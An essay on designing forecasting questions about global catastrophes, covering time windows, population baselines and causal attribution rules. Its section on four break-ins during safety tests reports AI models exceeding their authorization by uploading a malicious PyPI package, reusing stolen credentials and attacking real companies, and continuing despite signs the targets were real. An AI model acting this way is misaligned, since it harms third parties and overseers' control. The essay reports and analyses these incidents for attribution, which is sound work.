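One objection to a five-year window is that it excludes slow catastrophes by definition. Suppose climate change kills 830 million people at a steady rate over 40 years, mostly through hunger and disease. That is nearly 21 million deaths a year, about a third of the current number from all causes. Any five-year period would have about 104 million deaths, or 1.25% of humanity. This is one-eighth of the 10% threshold, so the question would resolve NO, although it would resolve YES if a nuclear war killed the same 830 million people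 within five years.

One argument for a short window is that sudden and slow losses are different dangers. A famine that arrives in one season can overwhelm governments that could have coped with the same shortfall over forty years by moving crops, building defenses or letting people migrate. A tournament also has room for only so many questions, and its organizers learn little from one that nearly everybody answers with a number close to zero. Slow harm can have its own questions, for example about crop yields or deaths from heat.

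I think this reply justifies leaving the question out, but it gives no reason to treat the omission as evidence that climate change is a small danger. Readers could easily draw that conclusion from a table of XPT results with rows for nuclear weapons, pathogens and AI but none for climate change.

Asking the question with the same window does not solve the problem. Metaculus asked whether a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to climate change or geoengineering. The community gave this a 5% chance at a time when it gave a 30% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, implying a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe from either cause by then. But the Ragnarök definition of a catastrophe also has the five-year limit, so the 1.5% covers only sudden climate disasters.

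The play-money prediction market *Will climate change decimate humans before 2050?* has no five-year limit and counts lost births as well as deaths. Its 144 traders put the chance at 8%, even though it ends fifty years earlier. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the time window, because the two crowds differ and traders gain little from tying up play money until 2050 to correct a price that is a few points too high.

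### The Americas after 1492

The depopulation of the Americas is a useful test because it was slow and few people would hesitate to call it a catastrophe. Fernández-Villaverde mentions both the Black Death and the diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas as past causes of population decline. Historians disagree widely about the numbers. For illustration, suppose that 60 million of the world's 500 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, and that the population there had fallen by 90% by 1600.

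The loss of 54 million people, or 10.8% of humanity, passes the 10% threshold if the window is a century long but falls far short if it is five years. With a steady decline, the worst five years would account for about 6 million people, or 1.2% of the world. The exact timing hardly matters, because reaching the threshold would require 50 million of the 54 million to be lost within a single five-year period. In fact, epidemics struck different regions at different times and returned in waves. Population growth in Europe and Asia made the net decline smaller still.

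Part of the trouble is that the question measures the loss against the world population, which is reasonable if it is meant to be about global catastrophe. But the result is uncomfortable even when the loss is measured against the Americas alone. A 90% loss over 108 years is a decline of 2.1% a year, or 10.1% in five years. If all of humanity declined at that steady rate, nine in ten people would be gone after 108 years, but the five-year loss would exceed the question's threshold for YES by only a tenth of a percentage point.

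### Disasters close to the deadline

A window also causes problems when a catastrophe begins shortly before the horizon. Suppose a war begins in January 2098 and kills 12% of humanity at an even pace over five years. By the end of 2099 it has killed 4.8%, so a question with a 2100 horizon resolves NO while the catastrophe is still under way.

The XPT's nuclear question required the five-year period to begin on or after June 15, 2022 and to end before the resolution date. A disaster that needs the full five years to reach 10% must therefore start at least five years before that date to count. If "by 2030" means before that year begins, such a disaster must start in the first 2.5 years of a 7.5-year window. In the 2100 version, it can start in the first 72.5 years of 77.5. The 2030 version so excludes a much larger share of slow disasters, and anyone comparing the two forecasts should allow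 for that.

The same rule can be misread when the disaster is fast. If the war kills 12% of humanity in 2098 alone, a five-year period from January 2095 to December 2099 contains all the deaths, and the answer is YES. A reader who assumes that the period must start with the war would extend it to the end of 2102 and answer NO. Stating that the period may begin before the disaster would prevent this.

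The Ragnarök series has a two-stage rule for near-extinction: the population must fall by at least 10% within five years and by at least 95% within 25. Any fall of 95% within 25 years already meets the 10% condition. If only 5% of the population remains after 25 years, the fractions that survive each of the five five-year periods multiply to 0.05, so at least one of them must be 0.55 or lower, a fall of at least 45%. The 10% condition is still useful because it identifies the catastrophe that the later losses must follow from. The question writer then has to say when the 25 years begin. If the population falls by 10% between 2040 and 2045 and the loss reaches 95% in 2067, the question resolves NO if the 25 years begin in 2040 and YES if they begin in 2045.

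The 25-year window also has to end before the question's scheduled resolution date. Metaculus has scheduled the AI version to resolve on June 15, 2101, which leaves room for the full 25 years only if the catastrophe begins by June 2076. After a catastrophe in 2098, the resolver would have to wait until 2123 or answer early. The version for "other risks", which Metaculus added later, is scheduled to resolve on December 31, 2124, exactly 25 years after it closes to forecasts. The community gives a 30% chance of a 95% loss after an AI catastrophe and 23.9% after one from another risk. These figures are comparable only if forecasters assumed that both questions allow the same 25 years.

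A resolution date well after the horizon also helps with simpler questions, because population estimates take time to compile. Tamay's main question closes on January 1, 2100 and is due to resolve the next day, before anyone could know how many people were alive at the end of 2099.

The million-year condition in the adversarial collaboration is a minimum duration. Unlike a window, it excludes disasters from which people recover, however sudden they were. FRI's Josh Rosenberg specified in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the million years must be continuous, so a single generation above the floor 400,000 years from now would change the resolution from YES to NO. A 50-year requirement could be checked by 2150, but it could show only that people had not recovered quickly.

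### Rules that catch slow losses

Question writers can include slow collapses in several ways, but each has some risk of also including ordinary demographic decline. The table applies these methods to two cases. In the slow collapse, the population falls by 2% a year, from 10 billion in 2060 to 5.45 billion in 2090. The low-fertility case is the *Lancet* projection from 2064 to 2100, which includes no disaster.

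| Rule | Slow collapse | Low fertility, no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in any five years | NO; falls 9.6% | NO; falls 1.4% |
| 10% in five years or 25% in twenty | YES after 14 years | NO; falls 5.5% in twenty years |
| 10% below the peak | YES after just over five years | NO, barely; 9.7% below in 2100 |
| 25% below the peak | YES after 14 years | NO |
| 10% below the UN's 2024 projection | YES within five years | YES; 14% below in 2100 |

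Using several windows, each with its own threshold, seems to me the best of these options. A loss of 25% in twenty years requires a decline of 1.4% a year, which is slow enough to include the example but five times as fast as the decline in the *Lancet* projection. This threshold is not completely safe, since Swanson and Tayman's extrapolation would probably cross it in the mid-2090s. Writers can also ask about each window separately instead of joining them with "or". If a forecaster gives 5% to the fast loss and 12% to either loss, the remaining 7% is their probability of a collapse that meets only the slower threshold.

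Measuring cumulative population loss from a peak is simpler, because the resolver needs only the highest population ever recorded and the current one. But the threshold has to be well above 10%, or a century of low birth rates could meet it. A two-hundred-year decline could meet even a 25% threshold, so the rule suits questions with a fairly near horizon.

A question can avoid windows altogether by asking for a number. Metaculus' *What will be the largest single-year population decline between 2021 to 2120?* (2021) has no threshold, and the median answer from its 17 forecasters is 2.0%. The slow collapse would also resolve it at 2.0%, as would a single year of 2.0% decline followed by full recovery, so the question is a poor guide to total population loss.

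Measuring the loss against a projected baseline has the advantage of including people who were never born because of the disaster. The climate market for 2050 does this, using the UN's 2022 projections, but its author allows better data to override them. In a version for 2070, *Will climate change decimate humans before 2070?*, a trader asked whether the 10% meant an absolute fall or one relative to projections. Stralor replied that it would be enough if studies showed that fertility below today's rates had caused a 10% decline. The trader asked again, because "decline" could still mean either.

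The more serious difficulty is that projections are often wrong. The UN's 2024 figure for the population in 2100 was 6% lower than the one it had published a decade earlier, so the revision alone equaled more than half of a 10% threshold. If the population peaks at 9 billion in 2056, as Campanario reports, it will be about 10% below the UN's current projection for that year, and a question with this rule could resolve YES without a catastrophe. A writer who wants a baseline should name one edition of the projections and set the threshold below the bottom of their uncertainty range. For 2100, the *Lancet* projection has a 95% range of 6.83 to 11.8 billion, so the 5.45 billion people left in the example would be below that range.

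## Writing the clause that names a cause

A question about a particular danger, such as nuclear war or AI, needs a cause clause, which defines when a catastrophe counts as due to that danger. This clause is hard to write because large disasters have many causes. A famine after a nuclear war depends on how much soot is in the air, but also on how much grain governments had stored and whether ships can still deliver it.

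### Four published clauses

The table compares the cause clauses of the Ragnarök series, the XPT, the adversarial collaboration and Manifold's prediction market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*.

| Question | Cause clause | What the resolver must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ragnarök, AI | A catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)" | Whether AI mattered more than the other causes |
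| XPT, nuclear weapons | Deaths that would have been at least "extremely unlikely" without the weapons' "substantial involvement" in the year before | What would have happened without the weapons |
| Adversarial collaboration, AI | Over 80% of a panel believes the catastrophe "would not have occurred without post-2022 developments of AI technology" | What would have happened if AI had stopped developing in 2022 |
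| Manifold, AI developers | The developer of the system "most causally responsible" for extinction | Which system mattered most, and who built it |

The word "principally" in the Ragnarök clause requires the resolver to rank causes. Suppose an AI system misreads radar data, two governments launch nuclear weapons in response, and most of the victims die in the famine that follows. The AI system started the chain, the weapons did the damage, and the famine killed the most people, but the clause gives no rule for choosing among them.

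The question's title adds another ambiguity. Metaculus asks whether a catastrophe would be due to an AI "failure-mode", and 468 forecasters give this a 25% chance. But the clause requires only that the catastrophe result from deploying AI. A war in which autonomous weapons work exactly as designed and kill a tenth of humanity would satisfy it. Forecasters who relied on the title probably left such wars out of their estimates.

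The XPT's nuclear question uses a slightly loosened version of the but-for test, under which a factor is a cause if the event would not have happened without it. The XPT's version also covers events that would have been extremely unlikely without the weapons. The criteria include a thought experiment for hard cases, in which the weapons unexpectedly fail. If the disaster would still have been about as likely, the weapons did not cause it. A war between nuclear powers that killed a tenth of humanity without a nuclear explosion would therefore not count.

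The criteria explicitly include deaths from nuclear winter, the cooling that follows when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight, but the one-year limit makes it unclear which of these deaths count. Suppose a nuclear exchange kills 3% of humanity at once, and famine kills another 4% in the first year, 3% in the second and 2% in the third. If the weapons must have been involved within a year before each death, only 7% counts and the answer is NO. If they must have been involved within a year before the disaster began, all 12% counts and the answer is YES. The organizers probably meant the second reading, since a nuclear winter would last for years, but the criteria don't say so.

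lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, applies almost the same wording to AI. The question, to which 76 forecasters gave a 2% chance, belongs to a Metaculus series based on a Forecasting Research Institute study of how to generate informative questions. The one-year limit does much less here. Countries have used nuclear weapons in war only in August 1945, so requiring their involvement within a particular year rules out a great deal. People use AI every day, so some AI system will have been involved in the year before almost any future disaster. Almost everything then depends on the word "substantial".

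Rosenberg and colleagues instead chose a fixed baseline, AI as it stood in 2022. Their criteria also make YES hard to reach, because more than 80% of the panel must agree. On a panel of ten, two doubters could produce a NO even if the other eight were certain. A participant who expects AI to cause a catastrophe, but in a way that leaves the evidence unclear, should therefore give a lower forecast than they would under a simple majority rule.

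For a question about smaller AI disasters, Rosenberg and colleagues clarified that the panel should consider whether the event would have passed the death or damage threshold without newer AI. This is more precise than asking whether the event would have occurred, but it gives odd results near the threshold of 10,000 deaths. Suppose an attack that would have killed 12,000 people with 2022 technology kills 90,000 because the attackers have better AI. Under this rule AI is not the cause, although it accounts for 78,000 of the deaths. Yet AI would be the cause if it raised the deaths from another attack from 9,000 to 11,000.

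### Where the but-for test goes wrong

The but-for test has two well-known failures. It counts remote conditions as causes, and it can fail to identify any cause when each of several factors would have been enough on its own.

Remote conditions are a particular problem for AI. Suppose a border dispute in 2060 leads to a nuclear war. By then, AI systems plan fuel deliveries, translate intercepted messages and draft the briefings that generals read. Without any AI progress since 2022, the world of 2060 would have different industries and armies, and probably different leaders, so this war would almost certainly not have happened. A panel that applied the adversarial collaboration's clause literally would have to attribute a war over territory to AI, along with nearly every other event of 2060.

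The XPT's thought experiment gives a more sensible answer because the resolver changes one thing shortly before the disaster instead of 38 years of history. If the AI systems had broken down in the week before the war, officers would have used telephones and interpreters, and the war would have been about as likely. But the test doesn't work in a world that depends on AI to run its ports, hospitals and power grids. A sudden breakdown there might itself be the catastrophe, so the resolver would learn nothing by imagining one.

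Gradual harm is difficult to attribute under either version. AI might weaken institutions through many small disruptions over decades, until they collapse in an ordinary crisis. No single AI system would then be necessary for the collapse, and the resolver would again have to imagine how the century would have gone without AI to judge whether all the systems together were necessary.

The opposite failure occurs under overdetermination, when two or more factors would each have been enough to produce the event. Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center gives the example of Ellen, who has asthma and eats lunch with two co-workers infected with the coronavirus. She catches it and dies. Exposure to either co-worker was probably enough, so whichever one her estate sues, it cannot show that she would have lived without that exposure.

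Suppose two engineered viruses spread in the same year, one designed with AI and the other without, and either would have killed the same 12% of humanity by itself. A but-for question about AI resolves NO, because the other virus would have killed just as many people without the AI-designed one. A but-for question about the other virus resolves NO for the same reason. Anyone who added up the forecasts for separate causes would miss this catastrophe.

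The Manifold market has the same gap. When several AI systems jointly cause extinction, the market resolves to every organization whose system was a "necessary" contributor. If either of two systems would have been enough on its own, neither was necessary, and no organization qualifies.

### Proximate cause

Courts exclude some remote causes by asking whether the law should limit liability even when one thing did produce another. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter in a law textbook, calls this question proximate cause and describes it as normative. It distinguishes this from cause in fact, the descriptive question of whether one thing produced another.

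Suppose a driver is speeding when a tree falls on the car and kills a passenger. At the legal speed, the car would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so speeding passes the but-for test. But speeding does not make trees more likely to fall, and a court would probably not treat it as the proximate cause. A resolver could apply the same reasoning to the war of 2060 by asking whether AI made such a war more likely or only affected when and how it happened.

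The disadvantage is that forecasting has no obvious counterpart to a judgment about who should be liable. Two resolvers with different views of AI companies might disagree about which causes are close enough to count. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, argues that proximity is a relative but objective causal relation, and that critics are wrong to conclude that no cause is nearer than another just because an event has many causes. If this is right, a resolver could rank causes without making a policy judgment.

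But nearness alone would be a poor rule for catastrophe questions. Hunger is a nearer cause of a famine death than the nuclear war that ruined the harvest, yet most writers would still want to count that death as nuclear. The XPT therefore needed its explicit rule about nuclear winter. Its criteria also call the but-for test "proximate cause", which could confuse a panelist with legal training. The words "substantial" and "within one year" exclude most of the remote causes that a proximity test would exclude in court.

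### Necessary elements and actual causes

The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright named in 1985, was designed for overdetermination. A factor is a cause under this test if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually occurred. In Ellen's case, one such set contains the lunch, her vulnerability and the first co-worker's infection. Together these were enough to kill her, but the lunch and her vulnerability alone would not have been. Another set contains the other co-worker's infection instead, so both infections are causes.

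Under this test, a very small contribution can count as a cause. Suppose a natural virus kills 10.5% of humanity and an AI-caused accident kills a further 0.3%. If the resolver leaves out one region, where the virus killed 0.7% of humanity, the remaining virus deaths come to 9.8%. Adding the accident brings the total to 10.1%, which passes a 10% threshold. The accident is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, although the virus alone would have passed the threshold.

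A simpler rule avoids this by counting AI as a cause if the loss would have stayed below the threshold without AI's contribution, or if AI's contribution alone would have passed the threshold. The table compares the three rules at a 10% threshold.

| What happens | But-for | NESS | But-for, or enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed virus and another virus would each kill the same 12% | NO | YES | YES |
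| AI kills 6% and a separate war kills 6% | YES | YES | YES |
| AI kills 0.3% and a natural virus kills 10.5% | NO | YES | NO |
| AI, a war and a natural virus each kill a separate 6% | NO | YES | NO |

The simpler rule still fails in the last case. Any two of the three disasters together pass the threshold, so none is necessary, and none is enough alone. A writer who thinks several simultaneous disasters are likely needs either NESS or a rule for dividing the loss among them.

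Another difficult case is a disaster that prevents a different one. Suppose an AI-designed virus kills 12% of humanity. Two countries had been about to start a war that would have killed just as many people, but their armies are now too sick to fight. Without the virus, the war would have happened, so the virus fails the but-for test even though it caused all the deaths.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation" that handles such cases. It starts from a model, which is a list of variables with an equation for how each depends on the others. In the version Halpern published in 2015, X = x is a cause of an outcome E if both occurred and changing X to some other value would prevent E while some set of other variables, W, is held at its actual values. No smaller part of X may satisfy these two conditions. If W is empty, the second condition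 is the but-for test.

For the virus and the war, let V be 1 if the virus spreads, N be 1 if the war begins, and D be 1 if a tenth of humanity dies. The equations are

N = 1 − V and D = max(V, N).

The actual values are V = 1, N = 0 and D = 1. Setting V to 0 makes N equal 1, so D remains 1 and the virus fails the but-for test. But setting V to 0 while holding N at its actual value of 0 makes D equal 0, so the virus is an actual cause.

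When either of two viruses would have been enough on its own, this version treats the two together as the cause and each virus as part of it. A clause based on the definition would have to say that being part of a cause is sufficient. The result also depends on which variables the model includes. A resolver who left out N, and recorded only that a tenth of humanity would have died either way, would conclude that the virus caused nothing.

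Few forecasters would want to read structural equations in resolution criteria, but a writer can put the main idea in plain words: "Ignore any disaster that would have happened only if this one had not." This sentence handles the prevented war, but the criteria also need the "enough alone" rule to handle the two simultaneous viruses.

### Failure, misuse and operator error

Even a perfect test of causation would not determine which kinds of AI disaster should count. An AI system might pursue goals that nobody gave it or do exactly what a terrorist asks, or a company might run a dangerous system carelessly. Someone forecasting "AI catastrophe" could mean any of these, and published questions treat them differently.

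Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths* excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is merely a tool, such as deaths in war. The developer market instead attributes deaths to the organization that built the AI, even if other people used the system to kill, unless the AI's role was trivial.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 deaths* uses control to decide whether AI caused a disaster. A disaster counts if a person tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the AI serves only as a research assistant. The market's creator would resolve cases in between as N/A. This seems honest, but many real attacks might be such cases, since a terrorist could choose the target and leave most of the technical work to an AI.

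Rosenberg and colleagues count misuse of AI only if it passes a but-for test. In their question about smaller disasters, the use of AI drones in Ukraine would not count, because similar violence could plausibly have happened without AI. A terrorist attack would count if AI had helped to make a bioweapon much more dangerous than the attacker could otherwise have obtained. Under the clarification, harm from AI acting autonomously also counts, but the final rule still requires developments after 2022. A disaster caused autonomously by an old system would therefore meet the clarification but not the final rule.

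Operator error is the hardest of these boundaries to draw, because in almost any AI disaster somebody will have built the system, given it access to something important and failed to stop it in time. Two Metaculus questions about AI malfunctions exclude incidents caused by human negligence, including a failure to monitor the system properly. The rogue AI market excludes cases in which operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Read literally, the market's wording could exclude a takeover by AI systems whose developers had published warnings about such behavior but released the systems anyway. Many people would consider such a takeover the central example of a rogue AI catastrophe.

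A negligence exclusion makes sense in a question about technical failures that careful operators could not have prevented. In a question about the danger from AI, it excludes much of that danger, since carelessness is one of the main ways risky technologies do harm. A writer who wants both figures can ask for the probability of any AI-caused disaster, then have forecasters divide it among technical failure, misuse and operator error.

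### Four break-ins during safety tests

A small real case from 2026 shows how much these choices matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. The model was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

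The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the package ran on 15 real systems, and that the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

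The damage was nowhere near catastrophic, so only the cause clauses are relevant here. The table shows how they would apply if each question's threshold had been met.

| Clause | Did AI cause the break-ins? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| XPT wording, applied to AI | YES | Without the models, nobody would have attacked these systems |
| 2022 baseline, over 80% of a panel | Probably YES | The AI of 2022 could not have carried out attacks like these |
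| Ragnarök | Disputed | Either the open connection or the models' conduct could be the principal cause |
| Malfunction, excluding negligence | Probably NO | Nobody had properly checked the connection or monitored the tests |
| Manifold, rogue AI | Disputed | The operators did not expect the attacks, but knew of milder forms of the behavior |
| Manifold, AI developers | Anthropic | The builder is responsible, even though an outside partner built the tests |

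The Ragnarök clause is also difficult to apply because it requires "deployment". These were safety tests, and one of the models was a research model not intended for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). One resolver might reasonably say that Anthropic had not deployed it, while another might say that giving a model a task and tools counts as deployment.

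Anthropic's view of the cause changed within about two months. On July 30 it called the three incidents it then knew about "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, in that they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated. Both the misconfiguration and the models' conduct can therefore pass the but-for test, and if the clause requires one principal cause, the resolver has to choose between them. A resolver who closed the question in August might well have chosen differently from one who waited until October.

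Unlike a historian of a war or famine, Anthropic's researchers could also return a model to a point in the incident, change the information in front of it, and run it again. Stronger signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. The missing information about authorization therefore looks like a but-for cause of the Opus 4.7 attack, while Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation explains much less of its behavior.

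The reruns also showed how much a single outcome can depend on luck. The research model originally stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, but it continued in most reruns. A resolver who knew only the original outcome would have thought the model considerably safer than it was.

Even with such experiments, the answer depends on what the resolver puts in the model's place. Without a model, there would have been no attack. But in a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures apply outside a simulation. On these figures, replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would have made harm much less likely, but not "extremely unlikely", as the XPT's wording requires. Under that wording, AI caused the harm, but the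 particular faults of Mythos 5 did not. A clause writer should therefore name the comparison: no AI, the AI of 2022, or a system that behaves as its developers intended.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, not through a misconfiguration. A resolver applying a negligence exclusion would therefore have to decide whether giving such a model internet access without its usual safeguards was itself negligent.

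## Assigning one collapse to war, disease and AI together

A civilizational collapse would probably have several causes, each making the others worse. The answer to a forecasting question would then depend heavily on its cause clause. In an invented example, the world has 8 billion people and the threshold is the death of a tenth of them, or 800 million.

In the 2040s, two countries fight a nuclear war. Soot and blockades ruin harvests far beyond their borders, and the war alone would kill 300 million people, mostly through hunger. A new, naturally occurring strain of influenza would kill 200 million by itself. Meanwhile, the AI systems that direct most of the world's shipments of grain, fuel and medicine start sending cargo to the wrong ports. In a normal year this failure would kill nobody, because human dispatchers would take over and stocks would last until they had rerouted the shipments.

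Together the three are much deadlier, and a billion people die within five years. Influenza spreads through the refugee camps, and imported grain never reaches the countries that lost their harvests. Many of the dispatchers who could have routed ships by hand are ill or in the army.

| Factors present | Deaths |
|---|---|
| War | 300 million |
| Disease | 200 million |
| AI failure | 0 |
| War and disease | 650 million |
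| War and AI failure | 450 million |
| Disease and AI failure | 250 million |
| All three | 1,000 million |

Only the last row describes what actually happens, so a resolver would have to estimate the others. The AI's role is undramatic, but Maas (2023) describes a similar concern that military AI might indirectly lead to a global catastrophe even if armies used it only for logistics or intelligence.

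### Three causes, and 165% of the deaths

The simplest way to measure a factor's effect is to estimate how many fewer people would have died without it. Without the war, 250 million people die instead of a billion, so removing it saves 750 million. Removing the disease saves 550 million, and removing the AI failure saves 350 million. These figures add up to 1,650 million, or 165% of the toll, because some deaths happened only through a combination of factors and are counted more than once. If a family starves because the war ruined its crops and the AI system misdirected the replacement grain, preventing either would have saved them, so their deaths count twice.

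If any one of the three had been absent, the toll would have been below 800 million. Each passes the but-for test, so separate questions about war, disease and AI all resolve YES.

But this applies the test to the catastrophe as a whole. A resolver could instead apply it to the deaths and ask whether 800 million people died who would otherwise have lived. Even the war caused only 750 million such deaths, so all three questions resolve NO. The XPT's nuclear question allows both readings because its but-for test refers to "the event", which could mean the whole disaster or the deaths the weapons caused.

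| Rule | War | Disease | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toll would have stayed below 800 million without it | YES | YES | YES |
| At least 800 million people would have lived without it | NO | NO | NO |
| It would have killed 800 million on its own | NO | NO | NO |
| Most of the dead would have lived without it | YES | YES | NO |
| Removing it saves more people than removing any other factor | YES | NO | NO |

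The NESS test gives the same answers as the first row, because the three factors together are the only combination that reaches the threshold. The third row is the strictest reading of "caused by". A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* used this reading when asked for a probability, and put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction "alone and directly" well below 0.1%, explicitly excluding nuclear war as a contributing factor to something later. That estimate answers a narrow question clearly, but it doesn't cover a collapse like this one.

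Most of these disagreements disappear when one factor easily passes the threshold on its own. Williams and colleagues use a threshold of only 10 million deaths, and the hypothetical war alone kills 300 million. At that threshold, every rule in the table except the first gives YES for the war. The first gives NO because disease and the AI failure would have killed 250 million people without the war.

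Under the adversarial collaboration's 80% rule, the answer for AI can depend on how widely panelists' estimates of the toll without the AI failure vary, even if the average estimate stays the same. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve around 650 million. With a standard deviation of 150 million, about 84% of panelists put the toll below 800 million, and the answer is YES. With a standard deviation of 200 million, only about 77% do, and the answer is NO.

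### Dividing the deaths with Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a group's winnings among its members when some of them achieve more together than apart. It also works for losses. The calculation adds the factors one at a time, assigns each factor the increase in deaths when it is added, and repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average number of deaths assigned to it across all the orders.

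If the war comes first, for instance, it adds 300 million deaths. Adding the disease raises the toll to 650 million, so the disease gets 350 million. Adding the AI failure raises the toll to a billion, so the AI failure gets the remaining 350 million.

| Order of adding factors | War | Disease | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, disease, AI | 300 | 350 | 350 |
| War, AI, disease | 300 | 550 | 150 |
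| Disease, war, AI | 450 | 200 | 350 |
| Disease, AI, war | 750 | 200 | 50 |
| AI, war, disease | 450 | 550 | 0 |
| AI, disease, war | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Average, in millions | 500 | 350 | 150 |

The shares add up to one billion deaths. They can also be calculated by separating the deaths each factor causes alone from those that occur only in combination. War alone causes 300 million deaths and disease alone causes 200 million. Combining war with disease adds 150 million, war with AI another 150 million, and disease with AI 50 million. The last 150 million occur only when all three are present. Shapley's method assumes an equal split of each joint toll among the factors that produced it. War therefore gets 300 + 75 + 75 + 50 = 500 million, and the AI failure gets 0 + 75 + 25 + 50 = 150 million, even though it would have been harmless alone.

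Equal splitting is a convention and doesn't measure how much each factor contributed. Someone who thinks the AI failure only made a war worse might attribute to the war all the deaths the two caused together. But the convention treats every factor alike, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which the factors are listed.

War accounts for exactly half the deaths, which is the largest share but not a majority. Under the Ragnarök wording, the answer for war is YES if "principally" means more than any other cause and NO if it means more than all other causes combined. Dictionaries support the first reading, but a careful resolver could choose the second, particularly when other causes account for half the deaths. Using the removal figures instead would not help, because both war and disease pass 50% on that measure.

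The method gives a different answer if it divides responsibility for crossing the threshold instead of for the deaths. Each combination of factors scores 1 if it kills at least 800 million people and 0 otherwise. Only the combination of all three scores 1, so in each order the factor added last gets all the responsibility. Each factor comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third. AI's share is therefore 33%, compared with 15% when the method divides the deaths.

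Shares of deaths do have a practical advantage when estimates are uncertain. If war and disease would have killed 820 million people instead of 650 million, the AI failure is no longer a but-for cause, and its share of the crossing drops from a third to zero. Its share of the deaths falls only from 150 million to about 93 million.

### When the AI failure comes two years earlier

In a variant of this scenario, the AI failure happens two years before the war and empties the world's grain reserves. Engineers repair the software long before the fighting starts, but governments never refill the reserves. The tolls in the first table stay the same.

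The removal figures and Shapley values don't change either, because they depend on which factors were present, not on when. The 2022 baseline also gives the same answer. But the XPT's wording requires substantial involvement within one year before the event, so the AI question switches from YES to NO unless the resolver treats the empty warehouses as continuing involvement, even though the number of deaths and their causes are the same.

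Assigning deaths to events in the order they happened also gives an odd result. The AI failure adds no deaths, the war then adds 450 million, and the influenza adds 550 million, which makes disease the principal cause. Historians naturally tell the story in this order, so a resolver relying on their accounts might divide the deaths this way without noticing they had made a choice.

If the grain shortage also started the war, preventing the AI failure would have prevented the war as well, leaving only the 200 million influenza deaths. The AI failure is then a but-for cause of 800 million deaths, more than the war is. That is exactly 10% of humanity, so a question that requires "at least 10%" resolves YES, while one that requires "more than 10%", as the XPT's did, resolves NO.

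### How epidemiologists count overlapping causes

Epidemiologists analyze deaths that have several causes using the attributable fraction, which is the share of deaths that would not have happened without a given risk factor. For the invented disaster, the fractions are 75% for war, 55% for disease and 35% for AI.

Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives an example of five people who died after exposure to several risks. Removing hepatitis C alone would have prevented 60% of the deaths, and so would removing smoking alone. Removing both would have prevented 80%, not 120%, because either change would have saved some of the same people. The article also cautions that if two risk factors account for 50% and 30% of deaths, the other 20% are not necessarily unexplained.

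In real data, the sum can exceed 100% by much more. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, analyzed cardiovascular disease among 2,217 people aged 40 and older in an American health survey. With the standard formula, the attributable fractions for six risk factors, including age, smoking and high blood pressure, add up to 239%. Adjusting each factor for the others lowers the total only to about 189%.

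Removing the factors one after another avoids double counting, but each factor's share then depends on the order. Smoking's share was 3.9% in one order and 20.8% in another, while age's went from 54.0% to 13.3%. Averaging over the possible orders, as Shapley's method does, gave 11.4% for smoking and 30.9% for age. The averages for all six factors add up to about 85%. The remaining 15% or so is disease that would have occurred without any of them.

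Whether attributable fractions can acceptably total more than 100% is still in dispute, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*. Those who accept such totals argue that several risk factors can contribute to the same case of disease. This seems right if each fraction is read as the share of cases that removing that factor would prevent, but not if the fractions are read as shares of a single total. *Attributable fraction for multiple risk factors* (2019) draws this distinction using the joint fraction, the share of cases due to all the factors together, which the separate fractions generally do not add up to.

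For question writers who want to assign each cause a share of the collapse, *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications* offers a method, borrowed from game theory, for dividing a risk among its joint causes. Its main argument is that no other method satisfies three principles it considers reasonable. This is a good reason to use one formula consistently, but a question writer who rejects any of the principles has no reason to accept the result.

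Attributable fractions can also mislead in court. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, note that people have interpreted the fraction as the likelihood that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. Forecasters could similarly misread AI's 35% fraction in the invented disaster as a 35% chance that AI caused the catastrophe. The fraction means that 35% fewer people would have died without AI, which certainly caused the catastrophe by the but-for test.

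Death certificates avoid all this by naming a single underlying cause, the disease, injury or violent event that started the chain leading to death. *Causal decomposition of summary measures of population health* (Mathers and colleagues, 2002) contrasts this approach with counterfactual analysis, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Assigning every death to one category produces totals that add up, which some policy uses require, but it often misses that a death had several causes. Mathers and colleagues recommend using both methods.

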